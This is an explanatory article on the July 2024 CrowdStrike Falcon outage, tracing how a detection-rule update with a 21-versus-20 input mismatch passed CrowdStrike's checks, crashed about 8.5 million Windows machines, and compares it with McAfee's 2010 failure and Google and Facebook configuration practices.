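# The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and configuration changes that escape software review

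## Detection content and software releases before 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers running its security software, Falcon. The computers that loaded the file crashed, and Microsoft estimated their number at about 8.5 million, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. CrowdStrike tested its software releases and sent them out in stages, but it classed this file as content, and it sent content to every customer at once.

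Companies that run software for large numbers of people normally have code controls, which are the review, testing, staged rollout and rollback required before new software reaches all users. Many companies also have a content exemption, which lets some changes skip those controls because the company classes them as content or configuration. CrowdStrike deliberately built a content exemption into the design of its product, for a reason that had some merit.

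### Code, configuration and canaries

Suppose a supermarket chain runs the same program on every till in its 500 shops. The program is code, so to change it, programmers have to write a new version, build it and install it on the tills. The price list is configuration, which is data that a running program reads and that determines how it behaves. Head office can change the price list tonight without releasing new software.

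The chain installs new versions of its till program through a staged rollout, releasing each version to successively larger groups of shops and checking each group before going on to the next. It first installs the new version in one shop, called the canary, and watches for a day. If the queues move normally, it installs the version in ten more shops, then a region, then the rest of its 500 shops. If the canary's tills freeze, the chain reinstalls the last version known to work, which is called a rollback.

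The price list gets none of this treatment. It goes to all 500 shops every night, because the prices have to match the advertisements and a list of numbers seems unlikely to break a till. But suppose the program calculates a price per kilo by dividing the price by the weight of the packet, and the programmers never considered a weight of zero. After three years without a zero on the list, a clerk enters one by mistake, the list goes out, and in the morning 500 shops cannot sell anything. The program had contained a latent fault the whole time, meaning an error in released software that does nothing until particular data triggers it. The careful rollout three years earlier could not have caught it, because no price list then in use would have triggered it.

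Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, written for people who run large services, loosely defines configuration as an "interface for modifying system behavior". It explains that configuration is useful when a system has to change quickly, because rebuilding and reinstalling a program takes too long. It also describes the risks. A code change usually comes in small steps, with review and tests along the way, whereas one configuration option can change a system's behavior dramatically. For example, a single bad firewall rule can lock an administrator out of the machine. Configuration also often exists in an environment that nobody tests or that cannot be tested.

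The term canary comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than it affected people. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version of a web service with a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If the company installs that version everywhere, 20% of all requests fail until somebody fixes the defect. If the company first sends 5% of its traffic to the new version, only 1% of all requests fail. The canary doesn't make the defect less likely or less severe, but it cuts the overall failure rate to a twentieth, provided that a person or program compares the canary with the rest of the service and stops the rollout when the two differ. The canary also has to be large enough, and run long enough, for the defect to appear.

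### The Falcon sensor

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on each computer they want to protect. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices for every other program. Windows closes an ordinary program that fails and keeps running, but when code in the kernel makes a serious error, Windows halts the whole machine and shows a blue screen.

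Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), published eight days after the outage, explains why security products run in the kernel. Kernel code can see activity across the whole system, such as a program starting or a file changing, and can intervene before the action completes. It can load early in the boot sequence, ahead of malware that hides by starting before ordinary programs do. It can also process heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Microsoft acknowledged that the drawback is reduced resilience. Kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so it needs much more validation than other code.

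Microsoft also pointed out that a vendor can keep a small part of its product in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and run the rest, including the part that reads content files, as an ordinary program that can crash and restart. Falcon read its content files in the kernel. Microsoft had moved some of its own services out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. Fonts are data supplied by others, and reading them in the kernel is risky because an error there stops the machine.

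Security vendors generally call new detection data for installed software a content update. CrowdStrike sends such data from the cloud between sensor releases and calls it Rapid Response Content. After the outage, the company described how this worked in two documents, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Windows programs on the same computer can exchange data through named pipes, which attackers sometimes abuse. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which had a new Template Type for detecting this abuse. A Template Type is a fixed set of fields that a detection rule can match on. Programmers write it in code and compile it into the sensor, so changing it requires a new version of the sensor. A separate definitions file records how many inputs each Template Type takes and what kind of data each input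 holds.

When a detection engineer learns of a new attack technique, they fill in the form to create a Template Instance, which is a single detection rule. Each field holds either a pattern, which the sensor compares with activity on the computer, or a wildcard, which matches anything. The engineer works in a cloud system, where a program called the Content Validator checks the new rule against the definitions file. If the rule passes, the system bundles it with others into a channel file and sends it to the sensors, which save it to disk. Channel file 291 carried the rules about named pipes. In a glossary for customers, CrowdStrike compared channel files to instruction manuals for the sensor.

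The Content Interpreter is the part of the sensor that reads a channel file and applies its rules. When Windows notifies the sensor that a program has created a named pipe, the sensor gathers the details into a list of input values, and the Content Interpreter compares those values with the patterns in the file. If they match, the sensor records the event, raises an alert or blocks the action, depending on the customer's settings.

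A Template Type detects nothing until it receives a Template Instance, which can use only the capabilities that the type provides. Testing a Template Type therefore covers only the instances available at the time. The Content Validator compared each instance with the definitions file but not with the code that would run it, so it could miss a mismatch between the two. In this case, the definitions file specified 21 fields and the code supplied only 20.

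### Two release paths

CrowdStrike released new sensor versions through one process and Rapid Response Content through another. The table lists the checks in each process, as CrowdStrike described them in its preliminary review and detailed them further two weeks later in its root cause analysis.

| Gate | Sensor release | Content update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Unit, integration, performance and stress tests, before and after programmers merge a change | The Content Validator's check of each Template Instance |
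| Manual tests | Yes | None |
| Stress test | Part of every release, with deliberately injected faults | One for each new Template Type, using a single test instance |
| Internal use | CrowdStrike's own computers run it first | None |
| Early adopters | A first group of customers | None |
| Microsoft driver certification | Every new Windows version of the sensor | None |
| Customer control | Policies for the latest version (N), one back (N-1) or two back (N-2) | None until after the outage |

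Microsoft's certification is demanding. According to Microsoft, a vendor has to test its driver in several ways, including automated code analysis and fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random or malformed input to see whether it breaks. CrowdStrike ran these tests at the end of its own testing, on the sensor together with the channel files current at the time. The certificate therefore covered a combination of code and content that the next content update replaced, possibly the same day.

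The customer policies also controlled only sensor versions and did not delay channel files. A hospital or airline that did not want to be the first to run new software could set its computers to N-1 or N-2. Large organisations commonly consider this prudent, and many set a few test machines to N and the rest further back. But a customer two versions behind still received a new rule at the same time as a customer on the latest version. CrowdStrike let customers choose whether to take content early or late only after the outage, as Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a House subcommittee in the hearing covered in The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024).

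As a further safeguard, CrowdStrike had designed the Content Interpreter, which ran in the kernel, to handle faulty content without crashing. Much of the case for exempting detection content from software review depended on the assumption that it would. If it had, a bad rule would have been only a nuisance, and the lighter release process would have been defensible.

CrowdStrike has maintained since the outage that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and not code, a claim that lawyers later had reason to argue over. That distinction alone does not explain which changes the company shipped outside sensor releases. The sensor's machine learning models for recognising malware are also mostly data, since a trained model is largely a set of numbers, but CrowdStrike shipped them only in sensor releases, with all the tests and stages a release involved. The items in Rapid Response Content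 seem to have had in common that the company wanted to change them often.

### The argument from speed

Vendors justify a lighter release process for detection content by arguing that attackers change their methods faster than anyone can release software. In the summary of its first review, CrowdStrike (2024) wrote that regular content updates let security products "quickly adapt to emerging threats". In the full review it described responding at "operational speed", and in the root cause analysis it added that content gives the kernel part of the sensor new information without any change to kernel code.

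Suppose a criminal group starts using a new technique on Monday. If detecting it requires a new version of the sensor, CrowdStrike has to write the code, test it, use it internally, try it on early adopters and take it through certification. Customers on N-2 then wait for two further releases, and by that time the group has moved on to something else. If the sensor already contains a general form for that family of techniques, an engineer can fill it in on Monday afternoon and protect everyone by evening. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), and it kept to that rate after the outage.

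Configuration changes are much faster than code changes. In a 2017 conference talk, *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice*, Sam Schaevitz, an engineer on Google's Gmail and Calendar services, gave rough orders of magnitude for recovering from a bad change: about a day for a program on users' own devices, about an hour for a program on the company's servers, and about a minute for configuration that a running program picks up by itself. These times seem to support the vendors' case that content is the quickest way to deliver protection, and they suggest that it is also the quickest to take back. But a rollback cannot help a computer that crashes before it can fetch the corrected file.

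The argument is a good case against putting a detection rule through the full software release process, but a much weaker one for sending the rule to everyone at once. Twelve updates a day is one every two hours, which leaves time for a short canary. Google's chapter on canaries considers a team that deploys 20 times a day and recommends making the canary much shorter rather than dropping it.

Staging has a drawback for security vendors that web companies do not face. During a live attack, customers in the last group go without protection that their supplier already has. For some updates, this may outweigh the risk of a fault, but not all updates are equally urgent. CrowdStrike sent the file of 19 July to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it by an hour or two for most customers would have meant collecting somewhat less data.

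### McAfee's update of April 2010

Fourteen years before the CrowdStrike outage, another security company disabled its customers' computers with a detection file. McAfee's antivirus software recognised malware by signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious files, and the company sent out new signatures in numbered DAT files. On 21 April 2010 it released DAT 5958, which included a new signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, an essential Windows program. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, described the false match the same day in *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010).

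The antivirus program then quarantined the file, as it would a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned that this would make a computer restart repeatedly and possibly show a blue screen. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave early estimates starting at 30,000 machines, and later coverage put the number in the tens of thousands, nearly all in businesses.

Many companies used a McAfee tool, ePolicy Orchestrator, to push new signatures to every machine on their network from one place. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted that the tool appeared to have spread the faulty file faster and that it could not undo the damage, because the affected computers had lost their network connection.

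McAfee had tested the file. *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown* (Yam) reproduced the company's apology, which blamed a recent change to its test environment. The IT blog 404 Tech Support (2010) gave more detail from a presentation by McAfee's president and a visiting engineer. An employee who had been with the company for about 15 years had altered the environment to match a defence customer's computers, and nobody had restored the standard configuration. This unreviewed configuration change inside the testing system hid the file's problem with XP Service Pack 3 and let the file through.

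McAfee promised to add tests for any release that touches critical system files. It also promised to put a list of such files in its cloud service, so that the software would check with the service before treating one of them as a virus. These measures would make a repeat of that mistake less likely, but they would not limit how many computers a bad file reaches if the tests miss something else.

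McAfee's software correctly applied a wrong rule and did harm by acting on it, whereas CrowdStrike's software failed while reading the rule. Still, the McAfee failure had shown that detection content could disable a computer as thoroughly as a faulty program could, and that the damage could prevent the computer from receiving the fix. George Kurtz, who co-founded CrowdStrike in 2012 and was its chief executive in 2024, was McAfee's chief technology officer at the time of the McAfee failure.

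### What Google and Facebook had published

Large internet companies had already suffered from the same problem with configuration on their own servers and had written down what they did about it, so security vendors did not have to work out a remedy for themselves.

Google's engineers write a standard report, or postmortem, after each significant failure. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017 by what triggered the outage. New versions of programs account for 37% and configuration changes for 31%, and no other trigger reaches 10%. These shares show that configuration changes are not harmless, but calculating the risk of a single change would also require knowing how many changes of each kind Google made. After reading postmortems that other companies had made public, the software engineer Dan Luu wrote in *Reading postmortems* that configuration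 bugs, ahead of bugs in code, were the most common cause of the really bad outages he had seen.

The advice that followed from this experience is fairly uniform. Google's chapter on configuration recommends that a company be able to deploy any configuration change gradually and roll it back. It adds that a change that could make the operator lose control of the system should reverse itself automatically, or at least stop spreading. Its example is a desktop computer that restores the old screen resolution unless the user confirms that the new one is readable, since a wrong setting might leave the user unable to see the button that would undo it. McAfee's customers were in that position in 2010, without an automatic reversal.

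Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* also advises that a program that receives implausible configuration should keep running on its previous configuration and alert somebody. For a detection product, that would mean rejecting the new file and continuing to use its previous rules.

*Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on building secure systems, recommends that engineers "Treat Configuration as Code". They should save each configuration change in a version history, have a colleague review it, and test it before deployment. The deployment system should enforce the review so that no one can put a change into production alone. This two-person approval protects against malicious insiders as well as mistakes.

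Spradlin and colleagues acknowledged that the industry was not following their advice. They wrote that an engineer who would never build a production program from a private, modified copy of the source code might readily deploy a configuration change that no one else had seen. Even companies that had adopted the principle were usually less rigorous with configuration than with code. They also conceded that some configuration does not suit this approach, and that engineers need a way to override the process in an emergency.

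Facebook's experience is the best evidence that a company can take all of these precautions and still move quickly. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Colyer, 2015) summarises a paper by Tang and colleagues on the company's system. Thousands of engineers were changing Facebook's configuration thousands of times a day, and every change went through up to four safeguards. First, a program checked the change against rules that engineers had written for that kind of configuration. A colleague then reviewed it the same way as code. If it affected the parts of the site that users see, it also went through automated tests in an isolated copy of the system. Finally, an automated canary released it into production in phases.

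The owner of each configuration wrote a specification for the canary, stating how many servers each phase would use, what to measure and what counted as failure. The first phase might use 20 servers and the second a full cluster of several thousand. One test compared users' click rates under the new and old configurations and failed the change if the rate dropped by more than a set percentage. The whole canary took about ten minutes. A change that passed then reached hundreds of thousands of servers around the world in about 15 seconds. Checking accounted for nearly all the delay, which was still short enough for a company making hundreds of times as many changes a day as CrowdStrike.

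CrowdStrike could not have copied everything Facebook did. Facebook owned its servers, could measure anything on them and could take a broken one out of service without asking anybody. CrowdStrike's sensors ran on customers' computers, in places such as hospitals and airports, where some machines were switched off and others were hard to reach. A ten-minute canary on a group of customers with limited monitoring might have missed a subtle fault. But because CrowdStrike could not go to a broken machine and fix it, an untested change was more dangerous for it than for Facebook, and it had more need to try changes on a small group first.

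Facebook's engineers used the same system to update machine learning models. When an AI company releases a newly trained or retrained model, it normally evaluates the model and publishes documents about it. The company can change other parts of its product at any time without a model release, including system prompts, classifier lists and routing rules. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before a user's text, on matters such as what tone to take or which subjects to avoid. A classifier list holds the categories, terms and thresholds that a filter uses to decide what to block or flag. A routing rule determines which model or server answers a request, so two people who type the same question may get answers from different models. A company can alter any of the three in minutes and change what millions of users receive, and several AI companies have since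 had failures that began with such a change.

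## How a missing input passed every check, February to July 2024

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the Falcon sensor to customers on 28 February 2024 with the fault that crashed their computers on 19 July. The fault went unnoticed for 142 days, during which CrowdStrike stress-tested the sensor's new Template Type for named pipes and sent customers four detection rules that used it, all of which worked. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more rules, and one of them triggered the fault.

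### Twenty values and twenty-one patterns

The definitions file declared 21 inputs for the Template Type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike did not explain why the numbers differed. The company fixed the mismatch by changing the sensor to supply 21 inputs, so 21 was evidently the intended number.

The cloud system builds the engineers' form from the definitions file, so the form had 21 boxes. The engineer who wrote the July rule filled in a box that the sensor was supposed to support. On their own, CrowdStrike's shorter accounts wrongly suggest that the rule had one field too many. According to the *Executive Summary* (CrowdStrike, 2024), the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress that one of the new configurations "contained an extra input".

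A small example shows why the mismatch could do no harm for months and then crash a computer. Suppose a program creates a named pipe. The sensor gathers 20 details about the event and puts them in a numbered list: value 1 is the pipe's name, "payroll", value 2 is the program that created it, and so on up to value 20. The Content Interpreter then compares this list with two rules, each of which has 21 patterns. (The contents are invented.)

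| Rule | Pattern 1 | Patterns 2 to 20 | Pattern 21 | What the Content Interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "payroll" | Wildcards | Wildcard | Compares value 1, needs no other value, and finds a match |
| B | "payroll" | Wildcards | "admin" | Compares value 1, then tries to fetch value 21, which does not exist |

Rule A could run for years on a sensor that supplies 20 inputs, because the interpreter does not look up a value for a wildcard. For rule B, the interpreter reads the memory just past the end of the list, where a 21st entry would be, and uses whatever is there. On 19 July, this crashed the computer.

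### Tests before and after the sensor's release

The mismatch would have been easiest to catch when programmers built the sensor from its source code, but CrowdStrike's build tools did not compare the number of inputs in the definitions file with the number in the code. On the day of the outage, the company wrote a patch that makes this comparison, so the check took about a day to write. The patch found no other Template Type with the wrong number, on Windows or any other system. The mismatch seems to have been a single mistake, which a simple count would have caught in February.

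CrowdStrike also tested the new type by hand and ran automated tests on every supported version of Windows. Tools generated the kind of activity that the type was meant to detect, and the tests checked that the data flowed through the sensor correctly and produced the right alerts. CrowdStrike chose 12 test cases to represent normal use. Their channel file contained hand-picked data with a wildcard in field 21 of every rule, so the tests never made the sensor fetch a 21st value. The company ran the same 12 cases during development and on the release builds.

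In written answers printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike said that version 7.11 went through "both routine and new tests" before its release, but it did not describe the new ones. Either no test used a real pattern in field 21 on a sensor that supplied 20 inputs, or no test that did so exposed the fault. Twenty-one tests, each with a real pattern in a different field, would have been enough to expose it, and CrowdStrike now requires such tests for every Template Type.

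Fuzzing, which feeds a program random input, might have found the fault even if nobody had thought to test field 21. CrowdStrike listed fuzzing among the tests it ran on each sensor before Microsoft certified it. But in August 2024 it reported that it had completed fuzz tests of this Template Type and was extending them to other parts of the sensor that handle detection content. That suggests the earlier fuzzing had not covered this part of the sensor. The channel files used for certification cannot have included a customer rule for the new type, because CrowdStrike sent out the first such rule six days after the sensor's release.

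On 5 March CrowdStrike ran the stress test on machines with different operating systems and workloads, to measure how much the new type slowed a computer down and how many events it produced. A rule that fires as often as possible suits that purpose, and CrowdStrike used one that matched any value in every field. Such a rule puts a heavy load on the sensor but does not require the Content Interpreter to fetch a particular value. The type passed, and CrowdStrike sent the first real rule to customers the same day.

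### The validator and the first four rules

After the stress test, the only check on each new rule was the Content Validator. It compared the July rule's 21 patterns with the 21 specified in the definitions file and passed the rule.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike blamed "a bug in the Content Validator" for letting through "problematic content data". TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) pointed out that the review did not describe the bug. Two weeks later, the company called it a logic error and explained that the validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. "Bug" is an odd word for this, since the validator correctly made the only comparison CrowdStrike had built it to make.

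Meyers told the subcommittee that the faulty rule was like an attempt to move a chess piece to a square that did not exist, and that the validators were meant to keep the pieces on the board. In those terms, the validator's board had 21 squares and the sensor's had 20, so the validator allowed a move to a square that the sensor did not have.

He also testified that the validator had been in use for more than a decade. If CrowdStrike sent at least 10 updates a day throughout that time, it had sent more than 36,000 before July 2024 without a failure of this kind. That record was good evidence that the validator caught badly written rules, and CrowdStrike's engineers understandably trusted it. But by the company's account, the inputs a rule used had never before differed from those the sensor supplied, so the record was no evidence of how the validator would handle a well-written rule for a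 Template Type that CrowdStrike had described incorrectly.

The rules already in use were just as uninformative. Every test and every release before 19 July left field 21 open:

| Date in 2024 | Test or release | Field 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 12 automated test cases | Wildcard in every rule |
| 5 March | Stress test with one test rule | Matches any value |
| 5 March | First rule sent to customers | Wildcard |
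| 8 to 24 April | Three more rules sent to customers | Wildcard in all three |
| 19 July | Two more rules sent to customers | A real pattern in one of them |

By then the first rule had run on customers' computers for 136 days, but this gave no evidence about field 21 because none of the four rules used that field. For most purposes, such use would be better evidence than a stress test, because customers' computers run a variety of software that no test laboratory could reproduce.

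The last safeguard would have been a bounds check on the customer's computer. In a bounds check, a program compares an entry's position with the length of the list before reading it, and refuses if the position is too high. The Content Interpreter is written in C++, which generally leaves such checks to the programmer, and the programmers had left this one out. Reading outside the bounds of a list was the sixth most common software weakness of 2024 in the catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025).

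CrowdStrike had limited what a rule could do in other ways, which may help explain why rules seemed safe to release so lightly. Its *Tech Analysis* (2024), written to rebut claims that attackers could exploit the fault, describes the interpreter as a fixed sequence of text comparisons. A rule cannot do general arithmetic, change its own instructions or reserve new memory, and it works only with the input text that the sensor provides. These restrictions made the fault much less useful to an attacker. But the restriction to the sensor's input text held only as long as the rule and the sensor used the same number of inputs.

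### Why so many checks counted as one

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July rules: the laboratory testing in March, its trust in the validator that automatically checked each rule, and the success of the earlier rules over months on customers' machines. All three depended on the sensor supplying the 21 inputs in the definitions file. The validator took that number from the file, and neither the tests nor the earlier rules tested whether the sensor supplied that many.

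Suppose a company has four checks, and each misses one fault in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four checks miss the same faults, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

CrowdStrike's checks differed in some of the faults they could catch. The stress test could have revealed a rule type that used too much memory, which the validator could not detect, and the development tests could have revealed a missing alert. But combining the checks gave no extra protection against a wrong count of inputs. The July rule would still have passed if CrowdStrike had run the stress test for another month or had a second validator read the same definitions file.

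A further check would have helped only if it used a different source of information. The build tools could have compared the definitions file with the code, a bounds check would have used the actual length of the list, and a test of the new rule on a sensor would have used the number of inputs the sensor supplied. CrowdStrike had none of these checks, any one of which would have exposed the mismatch or made it harmless.

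### A confluence of faults or a rule nobody ran

CrowdStrike attributed the outage to a "confluence" of three issues: the mismatch between 21 and 20 inputs, the missing bounds check, and the lack of a test with a real pattern in field 21. Meyers called it a "perfect storm". Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, questioned the comparison, remarking that perfect storms and hundred-year floods now seemed to happen every other year. When Mark Green, the chairman of the full committee, asked in writing why nobody had caught the mismatch, the company again cited a confluence of factors and denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage.

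The list of causes is accurate. If CrowdStrike had removed any one of the three, the July rule would not have crashed customers' computers. But all three were already present on 28 February, and the mismatch and the missing bounds check were in every copy of version 7.11, so the crash did not result from the rare coincidence that "perfect storm" implies. The only change on 19 July was that an engineer used field 21 as intended, in one of the first six rules. If that rule had not used it, a later one very probably would have. CrowdStrike's analysis contains no sign that anyone mistyped anything that day, although William Timmons, a congressman who questioned Meyers, called the incident a "fat finger".

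A simpler explanation is that nobody ran the new rule on a real sensor before sending it to customers. Delta Air Lines (2024) claimed in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike that a test on "even one computer" would have crashed that computer. This claim does not depend on the technical details that Delta got wrong. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike added the 21st field in July and changed it to a wildcard, but CrowdStrike had added the field in February, and the July rule replaced a wildcard with a real pattern.

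CrowdStrike's own statements largely support it. Meyers testified under oath that the process for testing content updates "was reliant on validators". He said that the July update had "tested as clean or good" and that the staff had followed the process. In its root cause analysis, the company concluded that it should also test new rules inside the Content Interpreter, and it now does this for every rule. When a congressman asked what would happen if the same fault occurred again, Meyers answered that CrowdStrike would detect it internally before it reached anyone else, which implies that the added testing would have caught the fault in July.

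Delta's claim is slightly too strong, because a program that reads past the end of a list may happen to read something harmless, so a single test computer might not have crashed on the first attempt. But Windows programs create named pipes constantly, and the same rule crashed millions of machines, so running a few test computers for a few minutes would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

The two explanations are compatible, since one describes how the fault got into the sensor and the other how it got past the release process. But they lead to different repairs. A company that focuses on the confluence will count the inputs, add the bounds check and write a test for field 21. All three checks would pass a rule that had the right number of fields but contained a pattern so slow to match that it froze the computer. Running each rule on a few real sensors would catch both the slow pattern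 and the missing input, even if nobody had anticipated either.

Such a test would not catch everything. McAfee missed a faulty file in 2010 because its test machines had been altered. A test would also miss a rule that fails only alongside a customer's unusual software. But the July rule failed under ordinary conditions, and trying it out would have taken little effort.

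## The crash of 19 July 2024 and what staging would have changed

CrowdStrike sent out the two new rules at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, when it was just after midnight in New York, early morning in London and early afternoon in Sydney. It withdrew them at 05:27. According to CrowdStrike, the file could affect Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor, were online at some point in those 78 minutes and received the update. It could therefore affect an airport check-in computer that ran around the clock, but not an office computer in Chicago that was switched off for the night.

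### One computer, from 04:09

Suppose the check-in computer is online at 04:09. Its sensor downloads the new version of channel file 291, saves it to disk and loads the rules into the Content Interpreter. Nothing happens until a program creates a named pipe and Windows notifies the sensor. Windows programs create named pipes all the time, so the wait is short.

When Windows halts, it can save a copy of part of the computer's memory, called a crash dump. In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike published an annotated dump from one of the failed computers, which shows the last steps:

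1. The sensor has gathered the details of the event into a list of 20 pointers. A pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. Each of these leads to a small record, which holds the length of a piece of text and the text's own location.
2. The new rule calls for the item at index 20, which appears in the dump in hexadecimal, as 14. Programmers count from zero, so index 20 is the 21st item.
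3. Each pointer takes up 8 bytes, so the Content Interpreter goes to the position 160 bytes after the start of the list. This is the first position beyond its end. The interpreter reads the number it finds there.
4. It checks that the number is not zero, which would mean an empty item. The number is not zero, so the interpreter treats it as a location and tries to read a record there.
5. The address is invalid. Windows detects the fault and halts the computer.

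The stray number was probably a text length joined to some leftover bytes, which the interpreter mistook for a memory address. The addresses in the dump show that the first of the 20 records began exactly where a 21st pointer would have been, and a record begins with the length of its text. The lower half of the stray number is 6a in hexadecimal, or 106, which is a plausible length. In a dump that Microsoft published from another computer, the lower half is 74, or 116. Such a number would rarely be a usable address, which may explain why the rule reliably crashed so many different computers.

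Windows halts the whole machine when a driver crashes because kernel code shares its memory with the rest of the operating system's core. An ordinary program has its own memory, so Windows can close the program, free its memory and carry on. When a driver uses an invalid address, Windows cannot determine whether the driver has also damaged data that belongs to the file system or another driver. If Windows kept running, it might write the damaged data to disk.

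CrowdStrike had designed the Content Interpreter to cope with faulty content, but it could not cope with this out-of-bounds read. Programmers can often write code that catches an error and lets the program continue, but that does not work for this error, according to its description in Microsoft's debugging tool. The sensor had to avoid the bad read altogether, and it lacked the bounds check needed to do that.

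### Why restarting did not help

The faulty file was still on the disk when the computer restarted. Settings that Microsoft found in the crash dump show that Windows loads the sensor's driver during startup, before anyone can log in. The sensor therefore read the faulty file again, Windows reported another named pipe, and the computer crashed again.

At 05:27 CrowdStrike released a corrected version of the file. Computers that were still running received it like any other update. Those that had crashed had to start, connect to the network and download the file before they crashed again, and some did. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the first alert to customers, advised restarting and using a network cable, because a wired connection comes up considerably faster than Wi-Fi. If the corrected file arrived in time, the sensor used it even though the faulty one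 was still in the same folder.

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to learn of the crashes, trace them to one file and send out a replacement, which is quick by most standards. In that time 8.5 million computers crashed, an average of about 109,000 a minute. At that rate, more than a million would have crashed even if CrowdStrike had reversed the update after ten minutes. The true number would probably have been higher, since computers already online are likely to have received the file early.

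Automatic rollback on the computer itself could have helped more. In the hearing published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned CrowdStrike, cited a 2007 update from the security company Symantec that caused blue screens. Symantec then built a mechanism to return a computer automatically to a working state, began releasing updates in increments and removed code from the kernel. CrowdStrike explained in its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) that a computer normally holds several versions of channel file 291. Many of the looping machines may therefore already have had a working version on disk, and a Falcon sensor that counted failed starts could conceivably have gone back to it.

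### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike published its first alert at 05:30 and added repair instructions an hour later. Somebody had to start each computer in safe mode or the Windows recovery environment, find the sensor's folder, delete the file whose name began with C-00000291, shut the machine down completely and start it again. The steps were not difficult, but Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, said that in rural areas it could take days for the right person to arrive. Meyers testified that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

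Encrypted disks slowed the repair. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the disk so that a thief cannot read it. A computer with BitLocker normally unlocks its disk as it starts, but it may require a recovery key when started in a repair mode. The key has 48 digits and is different for every machine. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* had users look up the key on a phone or another device and type it in. Some organisations kept their keys on servers that had also crashed, so they had to repair those servers first.

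Rented servers in a data centre needed a different method because the customer had no physical access to them. An administrator could detach the server's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and move the disk back. The administrator could also restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, but would lose whatever the server had saved since.

Microsoft released a repair program that ran from a USB stick and offered two methods, one of which used a minimal copy of Windows on the stick. CrowdStrike also produced a USB tool, and on 22 July it introduced automated repair. By the next day it had added its own faulty file to its cloud list of known harmful files, which could stop the restart loop on a computer with a strong network connection. Meyers testified that most of the recovery came after automation, which he said arrived "within the next day or so", though according to the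 company's written account it took three days.

Criminals took advantage of the confusion. By 22 July CrowdStrike was warning customers about a fake recovery manual that installed a program for stealing information.

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by the number of Windows sensors online as a percentage of the number a week earlier. This was above 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) gives the normal week-to-week variation as about 1%, so by 29 July the shortfall was no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. But the percentage covers all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If half of them had crashed, for example, a 3% shortfall on 24 July would have meant that about 6% of the crashed machines were still down.

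### Machines, flights and money

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to the use of CrowdStrike by many organisations that run critical services. It did not explain how it reached the estimate. A week later it noted that it had received crash reports from only some of the affected machines, because it samples reports and collects them only from customers who agree to share them.

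Hospitals cancelled operations, some American emergency call centres stopped working, banks could not process transactions and shops closed. The outage also affected the US Social Security Administration and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights on 19 July, or 4.6% of those scheduled.

Delta Air Lines was the worst hit of the large American carriers. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and it put the number of affected passengers at 1.3 million or slightly more. American Airlines had largely recovered by the first evening, and United took about three days. Delta's executives said they had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand, and that the program that tracks pilots and cabin crew could not keep up with the backlog of changes. The program was running again by about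 11 a.m. on the first day, but by then crews were in the wrong cities, and many reached their legal limit on working hours while they waited for colleagues. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems, and the dispute later went to court.

The most widely quoted loss estimate is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages and monitors the service status of about 6,000 technology companies. It left out Microsoft and estimated that the outage disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. It then estimated each sector's direct losses with its own financial model, which draws on data about past outages. The largest estimates were $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $0.86 billion for airlines,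 according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B* (2024).

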